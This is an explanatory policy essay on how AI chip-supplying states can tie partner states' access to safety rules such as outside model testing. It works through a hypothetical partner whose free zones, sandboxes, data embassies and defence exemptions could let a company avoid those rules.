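# Restricting partner states' access to AI capabilities so that safety rules are not evaded

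## What is restricted, and what counts as evasion

A few states control the supply of what others need for advanced artificial intelligence (AI): specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and trained models. They can attach conditions when they give partner states access. These conditions usually concern who may end up with the technology, but they can also concern safety. For example, the supplier may ask that outside experts test a powerful model before its developer releases it. The partner state may agree to this and still have, or later pass, a law that exempts some companies from the requirement.

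Here the *supplier state* is the state whose law controls the export of, or access to, an AI capability. The *partner state* is the friendly state that receives the capability under a licence, exception or agreement. A *safety rule* is a duty governing how people develop or use AI, such as a requirement to test before deployment or a ban on a particular use. A *special regime* is a set of rules in the partner's law that exempts certain places, bodies or uses from general duties. Free zones and defence carve-outs are examples.

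### State P, company C and zone Z

An invented case makes the problem easier to follow. Partner state P wants 20,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI data centres. They are for company C, which operates in Z, a free zone where part of P's national law does not apply. P has agreed with the supplier state that outsiders will test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before its deployment. (Operations are the arithmetic steps that a training run consumes, and their total is the usual measure of its size.)

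C could plausibly cross that line. US regulators measure a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the whole order comes to about 316 million. That rating corresponds to roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each chip. Assuming C's chips ran at 40% of that speed, 20,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in a little under five months.

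Suppose C finishes such a model and releases it without an outside test. If P's testing duty applies in Z, C has committed an ordinary breach of P's law, and P can punish it. If Z's special regime removes the duty, C has broken none of P's laws, and this is what evasion means here. It doesn't have to be planned. P may have written Z's exemption twenty years ago to attract banks, or may pass it a month after the chips arrive. In both cases the supplier has delivered the capability without getting the test. Many exemptions are harmless. For example, if P exempts firms in Z from a filing fee, they still have to get their models tested. An exemption becomes evasion when it removes a duty from an activity that the two states meant to cover, while the supply continues.

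### What the supplier can take back

"AI capability" covers five rather different things, and the supplier's position after delivery depends heavily on which of them it has supplied.

| Form of capability | What the supplier can still stop | What the partner keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | Further shipments, spare parts, some software | The chips, in working order |
| Rented computing power (use of chips in someone else's data centre) | The service, if the operator answers to the supplier state | Any model already trained and copied out |
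| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Updates only | A complete copy, which the holder can run, alter and pass on |
| Use of a hosted model (one that customers query over a network) | Access, customer by customer | Past outputs |
| Expert services | Further help | What the partner's engineers have learned |

Chips are hard to control once they are abroad. Under *Part 734* of the rules issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports, items of US origin remain subject to US export rules wherever they are. This gives the supplier grounds to prosecute someone, but no way to switch off a data centre in Z. Software keys, the codes that allow a customer to use hardware or renew its licence, give the supplier some control over equipment that needs new ones. BIS controls a key in the same way as the hardware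 it unlocks, and an export licence requirement introduced after the original sale applies to keys supplied from then on.

Weights are the hardest form of access to withdraw, since a supplier that has handed them over has nothing left to withhold that matters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule on remote access removed the United States' dedicated export classification for weights. A supplier can withdraw hosted models and rented computing power. If C had rented its computing power from a firm in the supplier state, that state could have ordered the firm to stop service on the day Z's exemption came to light. Because 20,000 chips are already in Z, the state can only refuse the next shipment.

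### How export control works

US export law is the most developed body of rules on AI chips, and its terms recur throughout the subject. Under BIS's *Part 736*, an exporter needs a licence only if the regulations require one. That depends on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, what they will use it for, and what else the parties are doing, such as financing a weapons project.

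A *licence* is permission that an exporter has to apply for, and it covers particular transactions. A *licence exception* is a standing permission; BIS's *Part 740* defines it as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence. An *end-use control* is a licence requirement that depends on what an item will be used for or who will use it. One applies to listed items that BIS considers sensitive if they are for a military end use or user, and others concern nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons.

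The rules also apply beyond the first sale. A *re-export* is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so C would make one if it gave its chips to P's army, even if the chips stayed where they were. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a *"deemed" export* to that person's country.

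None of these categories fits the evasion described above. If P exempts Z from testing, the chips stay where they are and C still owns them and uses them to train models, so no export, re-export or transfer has taken place. The supplier therefore has to write the safety rule into the permission it grants. Under BIS's General Prohibition Nine, breaking the terms of a licence or licence exception is itself a violation, and BIS says that complying with foreign law does not excuse anyone from US rules. P's legislature can remove a testing duty on its own if the duty exists only in P's law, but it cannot free C from a condition in a US licence.

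Goods in a US Foreign Trade Zone remain subject to US export rules. If the United States, as supplier, asks P to treat Z the same way, it is asking for something it already does in its own zones, at least for export control.

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* sorts countries into groups that determine which exceptions are open to them. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Countries in Group A:5 get the most favourable treatment.

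The lists are a blunt tool for judging a partner, and BIS has begun to supplement them. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into A:5. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), press coverage presented this as licence-free trade in advanced computing hardware, which overstated it. The licence requirement for advanced chips stayed, except for recipients that BIS had approved:

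- UAE government agencies in general, including the armed forces;
- the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, whose approval lapses after 270 days unless they become US companies;
- eight named AI companies with headquarters in the United States, along with their UAE subsidiaries.

Being in a favourable country group would therefore settle little for P, because C itself would have to be named on a list. The UAE list also includes the armed forces, the kind of body that a defence carve-out would exempt from a general AI law, so a supplier concerned about safety would want to know which rules bind them. BIS's reasons for the change, as relayed by Squire Patton Boggs, include defence cooperation, an AI cooperation framework and the UAE's system of trade controls, but not model testing.

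### Three aims that need different evidence

A supplier may restrict access for three reasons, and public argument often runs them together.

A supplier state may restrict access to keep the technology from rivals. It then needs to prevent *diversion*, in which someone passes a controlled item, or its use, to a party the supplier did not approve. A partner state would be diverting its chips if it quietly rented them to a laboratory whose owner is based in a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo).

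Security against theft is a separate matter, because C may be loyal and still lose a model's weights to a hacker or a dishonest employee.

The supplier may also want C to be careful with what it legitimately holds. C can fail to do this by releasing an untested model, even if every chip is in its rack, every customer is approved and every server is locked. An inspector who finds all 20,000 chips in Z learns something about diversion, very little about theft, and nothing about whether C tests its models.

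Most controls in force serve the first two aims. BIS (2026) said its November rule was meant to stop the circumvention of existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. For security, BIS requires permission to hand over a password when the person knows that doing so will release controlled software without authorisation. End-use controls come closest to the third aim because they concern what the recipient does, but they mostly forbid certain purposes, such as building a missile, and rarely prescribe how to carry out permitted activities carefully.

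Evidence from chip smuggling cases therefore applies only partly to safety rules. A supplier can learn from it whether licence conditions change companies' behaviour and how hard it is to see inside a foreign data centre. Evidence on whether one state can get another to maintain a standard of conduct in its own law comes mostly from other fields, such as data protection and competition law.

### The safety rules that exist in late 2026

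A supplier would find it hard to enforce rules abroad that it does not impose at home. A licence condition can legally go further than domestic law, but officials would have no domestic standard to copy, and P could fairly ask why C must follow rules that don't apply to C's American competitors.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found in February that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law.

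The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes its tiers. Developers of general-purpose models trained using more than 10^23 operations must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. Above 10^25, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office can also designate individual smaller models for this tier. The Act allows developers to do the evaluation themselves, but a voluntary code of practice under the Act calls for outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts.

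In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states. California's S.B. 53 covers models above 10^26 operations from developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and New York's RAISE Act adopted the same criterion. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws centre on a published safety framework, and they require developers to disclose whether they used outside testing but not to use it. Earlier drafts of both bills required outside testing, but legislators removed that duty. Illinois's S.B. 315, which CSIS listed as recently approved, does require third-party evaluation.

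At the federal level, the arrangements are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to models before deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the same month as the order, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. This restriction was compulsory, but it only limited who could use the models and did not require users to meet any standard.

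P's promise of compulsory outside testing before every deployment above 10^26 operations goes beyond what California, New York or the EU's Act requires, and only Illinois comes close. The EU has the stronger safety law, but US rules govern the chips P wants. Export licensing is a federal power, and there is no federal testing duty that a US official drafting C's licence could cite.

P's threshold is also high. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These estimates may well miss models whose developers disclose little, but a partner could still fully keep a promise set at 10^26 and have very few models to test.

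### Regulatory arbitrage

Economists and lawyers call choosing a place for its lax rules *regulatory arbitrage*. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe it as a sequence of moves. A government regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or shift the regulated activity to a laxer jurisdiction while hoping to keep serving the original customers. The government can tolerate this or extend its law to conduct abroad.

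Moving is hard for a business that depends on large physical assets, which a state can seize, and easy for one that delivers its service over the internet. Google, for instance, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law offered a fair-use defence, and made the resulting service available in Europe. In AI development, a data centre with 20,000 chips is about as hard to move as a factory, but a developer can easily move a training run by renting computing power in another country, without anyone shipping a chip.

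Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare, even among digital firms, partly because companies know that governments can respond. For example, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, the US Congress in 2018 required American companies to produce data under a warrant wherever they stored it. The judgement that evasion is rare is based on examples like this, not on a measured rate.

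The best-known case in AI concerns export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them elsewhere instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the top importers of advanced AI chips. These rankings are at best suggestive evidence of such renting, because they don't distinguish chips rented to Chinese customers from chips smuggled onward or used to meet local demand. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already forbade these rental arrangements, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

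There seems to be no comparable record of developers relocating to escape safety testing requirements. That is weak reassurance, because until very recently hardly any such requirements existed.

Evasion is also easier for C than in the standard account, because C does not have to move. It is already in Z, so a change in P's law would be enough to spare it the test. P may have its own reasons to make that change. Lancieri and colleagues point out that companies can share the gains from arbitrage with the state that hosts them, as happened in Ireland. As technology firms brought well-paid jobs and exports, the country had growing reason to keep taxes and regulation light, while other EU members bore part of the cost. If Z earns its fees and jobs from companies like C, some part of P's government will want to keep the exemption, even after P has signed an agreement on testing.

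## Examining a partner's law for exemptions

The exemptions that matter may be outside P's AI law. For example, a twenty-year-old statute on free zones could exempt company C from outside testing without ever mentioning AI. The supplier's lawyers should therefore start with the duties they need P to enforce, then search all of P's law for anything that would block one of them.

Outside testing before deployment involves several duties. C has to count the operations a training run uses and tell a regulator when the run passes 10^26. It also has to give outsiders enough access to test the model and delay the release until they finish. Someone in P needs the power to inspect C's records and punish C. A zone statute that left all of C's duties in force but kept national inspectors out would do nearly as much damage as repealing those duties.

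For each duty on the list, the lawyers then ask:

- who is exempt (holders of a zone licence, the armed forces, foreign governments);
- where the exemption applies, and whether it follows the company when it works elsewhere in the country;
- what uses it covers;
- who can grant a new exemption, and whether they have to publish it.

The last item is easy to neglect because it concerns exemptions that don't exist yet. If only P's parliament can create an exemption, the supplier will probably have months of warning, but if an official in Z can create one by signing a licence, the supplier may not learn of it until the press reports it.

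Definitions need the same treatment, since a narrow definition works like an exemption. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes research, testing and development work on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. That is sensible for a laboratory experiment, but if P defined "deployment" as release to the public, C could run an untested model inside its own business for years without breaking P's law.

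Many real partners impose no duty to be exempt from, so the exercise would end at the first step. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, as they stood at the end of July 2026. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty placed a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. P is therefore an unusually good partner on paper, and its exemptions matter because it has a rule that developers would have reason to avoid.

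### Free zones

Most free zones relax customs duties or limits on foreign ownership and leave the rest of national law in place. A few, such as the financial free zones of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), replace much of that law. Under a federal law of 2004, these zones are exempt from federal civil and commercial law, but not from federal criminal law or the rules on money laundering. The zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own courts and commercial codes, modelled largely on English law, because foreign banks wanted contract law they already knew.

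Under a statute like that, whether a safety rule applies inside a zone depends on how the legislature has classified the rule. If P had copied the UAE's formula, an administrative duty to test models would probably not apply in Z, but a criminal offence of releasing an untested model would. Classification can be arguable, so the supplier would want a written opinion from P's government on whether the testing duty is administrative or criminal.

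The UAE's 2021 personal data law excludes free-zone companies only if their zone has its own data protection legislation. Excluded companies are therefore still subject to data protection rules, but the clause is weak because it doesn't require the zone's rules to be as strict as the federal ones.

This suggests that a supplier can tell an ordinary zone from a means of evasion by checking whether the zone replaces the rules it lifts. A bank in a financial zone is exempt from one body of company law but subject to another, whereas C is exempt from the testing duty and has no other duty in its place. A supplier should worry more if Z also admits companies that only register there and work elsewhere, since the exemption could then cover a data centre anywhere in P. Tax treaties already contain tests for special regimes of this kind.

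### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that a host country shields from its own authorities so that a foreign state can keep data there. The first, Estonia's, was meant to ensure continuity of government. In 2007 attackers took down 58 Estonian websites, including those of the government and several banks. The Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* traces Estonia's interest in keeping copies of its systems abroad to that attack. Luxembourg has hosted an extension of the Estonian government's cloud since 2018 and also hosts Monaco's data.

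Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, told Euronews (2019) that the country's data centre in Luxembourg was "our territory, our jurisdiction". The two countries' agreement on the centre, printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), grants less than that. Luxembourg officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, which the agreement presumes in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, and its data have the status of state archives. But Article 8 places the agreement under international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg law, and no article puts the centre under Estonian law. The Luxembourg government's memorandum adds that the centre is not legally an embassy and that no individual gains immunity.

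A Luxembourg rule on AI would therefore seem to apply inside the room, but Luxembourg could not enforce it because the agreement keeps its inspectors out. This is why the supplier's list has to include powers of inspection.

The premises that Luxembourg provides for Estonian data and information systems give no reason for concern. Article 7 forbids any use incompatible with the agreement's purpose, so a commercial training run there would be hard to justify. The arrangement also needed an act of parliament, which Luxembourg published in its official journal in December 2017, according to the Chambre des Députés' *7185 Dossier Complet* (2017). Either state can end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice. That would trouble an AI supplier, because C could finish about five training runs of 10^26 operations on its 20,000 chips in that time.

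Saudi Arabia has proposed something much broader. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments for a month. A "hub", as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains, can be a whole data centre or an isolated part of one. Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies With Publication of Draft Global AI Hub*, describe three types:

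- In a *private hub*, a foreign government runs the site for its own sole use, under its own law and a treaty with Saudi Arabia.
- In an *extended hub*, a company runs the site under the foreign government's law, by arrangement with that government and the Saudi authorities.
- In a *virtual hub*, a service provider that the Saudi authorities have approved offers space to its customers under the law of a designated foreign state.

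Private hubs resemble the Estonian case, except that the guest's law would govern them. Virtual hubs are the ones that could undo a safety rule, because the provider designates the country whose law will govern "customer content". Pinsent Masons says this content includes software, applications and data, so model weights would very likely count. In effect, a company could then choose which country's safety law applies to a model, from among the states the Saudi authorities accept.

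The chosen law might not apply either. The evaluation duties in the EU's AI Act bind developers who place models on the EU market. If a provider designated the law of an EU member state for a model that C sold only in the Gulf, Saudi law would not apply, and the Act probably would not either. Supervision would have a similar gap. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* reports that the foreign state's authorities would oversee and investigate customer content, but the content would be in a building in another country. Saudi courts could assist those authorities.

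The draft has some protections. Guest governments must ensure that hubs comply with international law and restrictions on the use of technology, and in an extended hub the foreign government must guarantee the operator's compliance. Saudi Arabia could also withdraw much faster than Luxembourg. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, the Council of Ministers or its delegate could end an arrangement, and privileges would then last for an agreed period or up to 120 days. But the grounds for ending one are national interest and diplomatic difficulty, so a supplier could not count on Saudi Arabia to do so over an untested model.

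The draft law still appears to be only a proposal. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported in January that the kingdom had not enacted it. A lawyer advising a supplier would need to check its status again and compare any final text with the consultation version, since details such as the rules on virtual hubs may change.

The draft law would not itself let Saudi Arabia obtain AI chips that US export controls bar, although Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders thought in 2025 that it would. The US rules depend on where a chip physically goes and who will use it, and a chip in Riyadh is in Saudi Arabia whichever country's law governs the data on it. At most, the law could make the US government more willing to grant a licence, on the theory that an American operator under American law is a safer recipient.

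Hosts may also limit the spread of data embassies. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM in October 2026 that guests are asking a country to accept sensitive work on its territory that the country cannot see. That is a good reason for a government to refuse. But governments will probably become less reluctant as the rent rises, and a commercial AI company would pay far more than a foreign government storing its land registry.

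### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a new product under an official's supervision, with some rules relaxed. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up. A company in a sandbox works for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority, which can suspend testing if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it does not face administrative fines for breaches of the Act, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

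Under that design, the regulator sees more of a company inside the sandbox than outside, and might scrutinize the developer of a powerful model more closely. Other designs mainly waive rules. A bill that US Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025 would let AI companies apply for relief from federal rules for renewable two-year periods.

P needs to check whether the sandbox can suspend the outside test itself. A start-up that tries a medical chatbot on fifty volunteers needs relief from rules written for finished products. C has no comparable need, because an outside test before release is already a trial under controlled conditions. If Z's authority could admit a model above 10^26 operations, waive the test and renew the waiver without limit, the sandbox would allow a permanent exemption.

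### Military and national-security exclusions

Defence and national-security carve-outs recur across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, so a partner without one would be unusual. A supplier with its own carve-out can hardly demand that P abolish one. The reasons for these carve-outs are mostly reasonable. Armies can't publish the weaknesses of their systems, and civilian regulators often lack security clearance. The EU also has a constitutional reason, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

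The scope of an exemption depends on its wording. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems in so far as someone markets or uses them *exclusively* for military, defence or national-security purposes, regardless of the type of organisation. A private contractor can therefore use the exemption, but a developer that sells the same system to the army and to hospitals cannot. The Act's preamble clarifies that a military system becomes subject to the rules again when someone uses it for civilian purposes.

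The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has looser exemptions. Its Article 3 excludes national defence and does not require states to apply the treaty to activities *related to* protecting their national-security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. "Related to" covers far more than "exclusively for". If P adopted the looser phrase, C could argue that a general-purpose model was exempt because P's intelligence service was one of its customers.

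The line between military and civilian use is hard to draw for general-purpose models, because the same weights can plan a supply convoy and answer schoolchildren's questions. C might train a model under a defence contract, exempt from the test, and offer it to the public a year later. An exemption becomes a means of evasion if it still applies once the model is in civilian use, or if the developer can claim it without a decision by an accountable official. The EU's wording should prevent the first of these. It is harder to know whether national authorities would notice a change of use, since they would be relying on the developer to report it and would never have examined the system.

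### Comparability findings in arms exports

A supplier can make a single formal decision, called a *comparability finding*, that a partner's law is strict enough to justify easier access, rather than listing exemptions one by one. The EU makes such decisions about foreign data-protection law, and the United States has made them about arms exports.

For decades, an exemption in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations let US companies send most unclassified military goods to Canada without a licence. The State Department cut the exemption back sharply in 1999, after investigators found that some US goods had passed through Canada to countries that could not lawfully have bought them from the United States. Canadian law was partly responsible, because it did not control all the items on the US list and did little to regulate who could handle them inside Canada.

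Canada widened its export controls and amended its Defence Production Act, so that companies had to register with the government before they could possess, examine or transfer controlled goods. The State Department restored much of the exemption in 2001.

In 2002, when the United States was considering similar exemptions for Australia and the United Kingdom, Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that governments should agree beforehand which items they control and who may have access to them. They should then monitor how the arrangement works and keep adequate means of enforcement. A supplier that rewards good partners with less paperwork makes enforcement harder, because licence applications record who asked for what, and investigators lose that record when exporters no longer need to apply.

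The Australian and British exemption came more than twenty years later, through AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership. A US law of December 2023 required the US government to determine whether each country had export controls comparable to the American ones and a comparable exemption for US exporters. The State Department declined to find that they did in April 2024, but it made that finding in August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. Australia had meanwhile passed a law making it an offence to supply controlled military technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit. The United States still limited the exemption to approved users and excluded a list of technologies.

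These cases are fairly good evidence that a supplier can get a partner to change its law when the partner wants something in return. Canada acted within about two years of losing most of its exemption, and Australia acted while the finding was pending. Both are close allies whose defence industries depend heavily on American supply, so a partner with other suppliers might be less willing to act.

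The findings also compared rules about custody, meaning who may hold an item and pass it on. They did not assess how carefully Canadian engineers maintained their radios. A comparability finding about AI safety would require the supplier to judge whether P's tests were as demanding as its own, and the arms cases offer little help with that. The Canadian case also shows that a weakness in an exemption can go unnoticed for decades. Investigators discovered it by tracing diverted goods, long after the exemption took effect.

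### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Some researchers would have an international body do the comparison. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or models. A state would qualify by adopting minimum standards in its own law and showing that it could enforce them. Member states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export AI inputs to them, including specialised chips.

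Trager and colleagues suggest a three-part licensing system as one possible standard. Developers would need permission to build and deploy models above a computing threshold (for example, 10^24 operations). Companies that train such models would need a licence of their own. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 chips would also need a licence, and could not serve unlicensed customers. All three requirements would apply to C.

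The cleverest part of Trager and colleagues' design is that a state's own certification would depend on having the trade restrictions in its law. Sanctions usually fail because each country would rather let others bear the cost. Under this design, a state that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour would risk losing its own access, so governments would have to coordinate to *avoid* enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues concede that the scheme would be harder to launch, and the exit of a major market could unravel it.

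Certification by jurisdiction would give AI companies in P that gain nothing from zone Z a reason to lobby against its exemption. The exemption puts C's chips at risk under an ordinary licence, but under certification it would put every AI company in P at risk. This depends on the certifier treating P and Z as one jurisdiction. If P could obtain a certificate that excluded Z, suppliers would have to make sure that no chips reached Z from the rest of the country, and P's companies would no longer have that reason to lobby.

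Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of that treaty may export nuclear material only to states under international safeguards. Under the chips agreement, chip-producing states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that an international AI agency had not found compliant.

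Belfield would make access depend on safety rules only in a final stage, after other controls are in place. Producers would first give chips unique identifiers and record them in a registry. A chain of custody with random audits would come next, followed by security features on the chips themselves.

He gives two main reasons this could work. Only a few countries make advanced chips and the equipment for producing them, so the agreement needs few active members. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state can't escape the restrictions by stockpiling them. Producing countries would also have a selfish motive, because they would not want a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, to undercut their own regulated companies. The point about chips going out of date is weaker for a single case like C's, because chips stay useful for far longer than the few months C needs to pass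 the threshold.

Both proposals face the objection that certifiers are political. Trager and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have partly divergent interests in AI, and that some governments might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets. They respond mostly with institutional safeguards. Each state would inspect its own companies, and the organisation would examine only that state's regulatory system. States with advanced AI industries could have reserved seats on the board, as advanced nuclear states do at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and other states would still have a say. Belfield considers the complaint that the arrangement would create an unfair hierarchy of states. He answers that US chip controls already affect the whole world market, and that his agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain access.

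Events since then have made the objection harder to dismiss. Belfield named the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers without an effective system for regulating advanced AI, and expected them to resent limits. The UAE has since moved into the most favoured US country group. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the UAE is ahead of Saudi Arabia partly because of its defence ties and export-control cooperation that is more visible to Washington. Democratic lawmakers have also asked whether an Abu Dhabi investor's purchase of 49% of the Trump family's crypto venture influenced chip approvals. Nobody has proved that it did, but a single supplier state made the decision to favour the UAE, and a comparison of safety rules played no visible part in it. An international body might do better, though the same governments would sit on its board.

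The other objection is that written law differs from practice, and two surveys suggest that it does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and compliance. It relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential supervision. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its results.

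Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would assess whether a country achieves defined outcomes, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does with money laundering. FATF scores countries on eleven outcomes as well as on their statutes, and places those that perform poorly on a grey or black list. It has applied this process to the UAE, which has extensive free zones. FATF put the country on its grey list in 2022 and removed it in 2024, after the government had made reforms. Smaller states could also ask the proposed organisation to monitor companies for them.

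The method may transfer poorly to AI. FATF can examine thousands of suspicious-transaction reports, investigations and convictions. By CSIS's count, models above 10^26 operations are so rare that an assessor in P might have one test to examine, or none, and could not tell whether the regulator enforces the rule or has never had to. For some years, the assessor would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the regulator employs people who could run a test and whether it has ever refused a company anything. A lower threshold would give P's regulator more cases, and so give the assessor more evidence.

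### Applying the procedure to zone Z

Suppose the supplier's lawyers now go through P's statutes, decrees and treaties with the testing duty in hand. They find six provisions.

| Provision in P's law | Who, where and what use | Who can widen it | Effect on outside testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free-zone statute | Any company licensed in Z, for all its activities | Z's authority, by issuing a licence | Removes the duty; Z has no rule of its own |
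| Definition of "deployment" in the AI law | Any developer, anywhere, that keeps a model for internal use | The developer, by not releasing the model | The duty never arises |
| Defence clause in the AI law | Anyone doing work "related to" national security, anywhere | The defence minister, by unpublished order | Removes the duty |
| Sandbox decree | Companies that Z's authority admits | Z's authority, for a year at a time without limit | Suspends the duty |
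| Power to host data embassies | Foreign governments and their operators, at agreed sites | The cabinet, by treaty | None yet; could keep inspectors out |
| Filing-fee waiver | All companies in Z | The finance ministry | None |

The free-zone statute is the urgent problem, because it already covers C and everything C does. P's parliament could fix it by adding a sentence that extends the testing duty to Z. But the same zone authority controls the sandbox decree, and it earns its income from companies like C. The two provisions have to change together, because if parliament amended only the statute, the authority could admit C to the sandbox the following week and exempt it again without anyone's approval.

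The defence clause is harder to address, because the supplier has no good ground to object to an exemption for P's army and may never see the minister's orders. It could reasonably ask P to replace "related to" with "exclusively for", so that C could not rely on one military customer to exempt a model it also sells to the public. If the supplier cares about what C does with a powerful model before release, P would also need to amend the definition of deployment.

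P has no data embassy, so the supplier should ask for a promise about how that power will be used in future. The fee waiver can stay. The supplier should settle the other changes while C is still waiting for its chips, because P's government will have less reason to confront Z's authority once all 20,000 chips are running.

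## Licensing chips and rented computing power

A supplier state can hold back C's chips, or attach a testing duty to them, only if its law requires a licence for the shipment. US law can require a licence for advanced AI chips on any of three grounds: the country they are going to, who owns the company receiving them, and how that company will use them.

### Destination, ownership and use

The simplest trigger for a licence requirement is the destination. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any country on a list, whoever the customer is. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 listed countries before November 2026 and about 45 since. The rule is easy to follow, because an exporter normally knows where it is sending its goods. But it applies equally to universities and front companies in listed countries, and it does not cover Chinese companies that rent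 chips in unlisted ones.

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they are for a company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. This covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm, for example. BIS presumes it will refuse such sales, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), apart from a narrow route for less powerful chips going to China or Macau. This ownership rule does not work when a company hides its owner, and before November 2026 many companies thought it did not cover rentals.

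A use trigger depends on what a company does, so it can apply to a company of any nationality in any country. It is the hardest of the three triggers to comply with, because the exporter has to predict what its customer will do, and the customer can change its plans after delivery.

| Trigger | What the exporter must find out | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destination | Where the chips are going | Every recipient in a listed country, careful or careless | Everyone in an unlisted country |
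| Ownership | Who ultimately owns the recipient | D:5 companies and their subsidiaries worldwide | Hidden owners; careless companies with acceptable owners |
| Use | What the recipient will do, now and later | The use that officials have named, in any country | Uses nobody has named; changes nobody reports |

None of these restrictions stops a careless company with a respectable owner in an unlisted country, unless officials have defined its carelessness as a restricted use.

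The crudest trigger, which requires a licence for every recipient in P, lets a supplier concerned about safety attach a testing condition to each licence, including C's. Narrower triggers spare most companies the paperwork, but the supplier cannot impose licence conditions on the companies they exempt.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly required a licence to export AI chips almost anywhere, with looser rules for countries and companies it trusted. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers. Companies based in 18 allied countries could receive chips there under a licence exception. Most other countries had quotas, and a government could get a larger quota by signing an agreement with the United States. Countries under an arms embargo could receive almost no chips.

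The rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempted small orders from the licence requirement, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient. The White House described this as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. C's order is nearly twelve times that.

Operators of large data centres could apply to become "validated end users", which would let them receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes two versions of this status. Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could seek universal status, with limits on where they put their computing power, while those from most other countries could seek national status.

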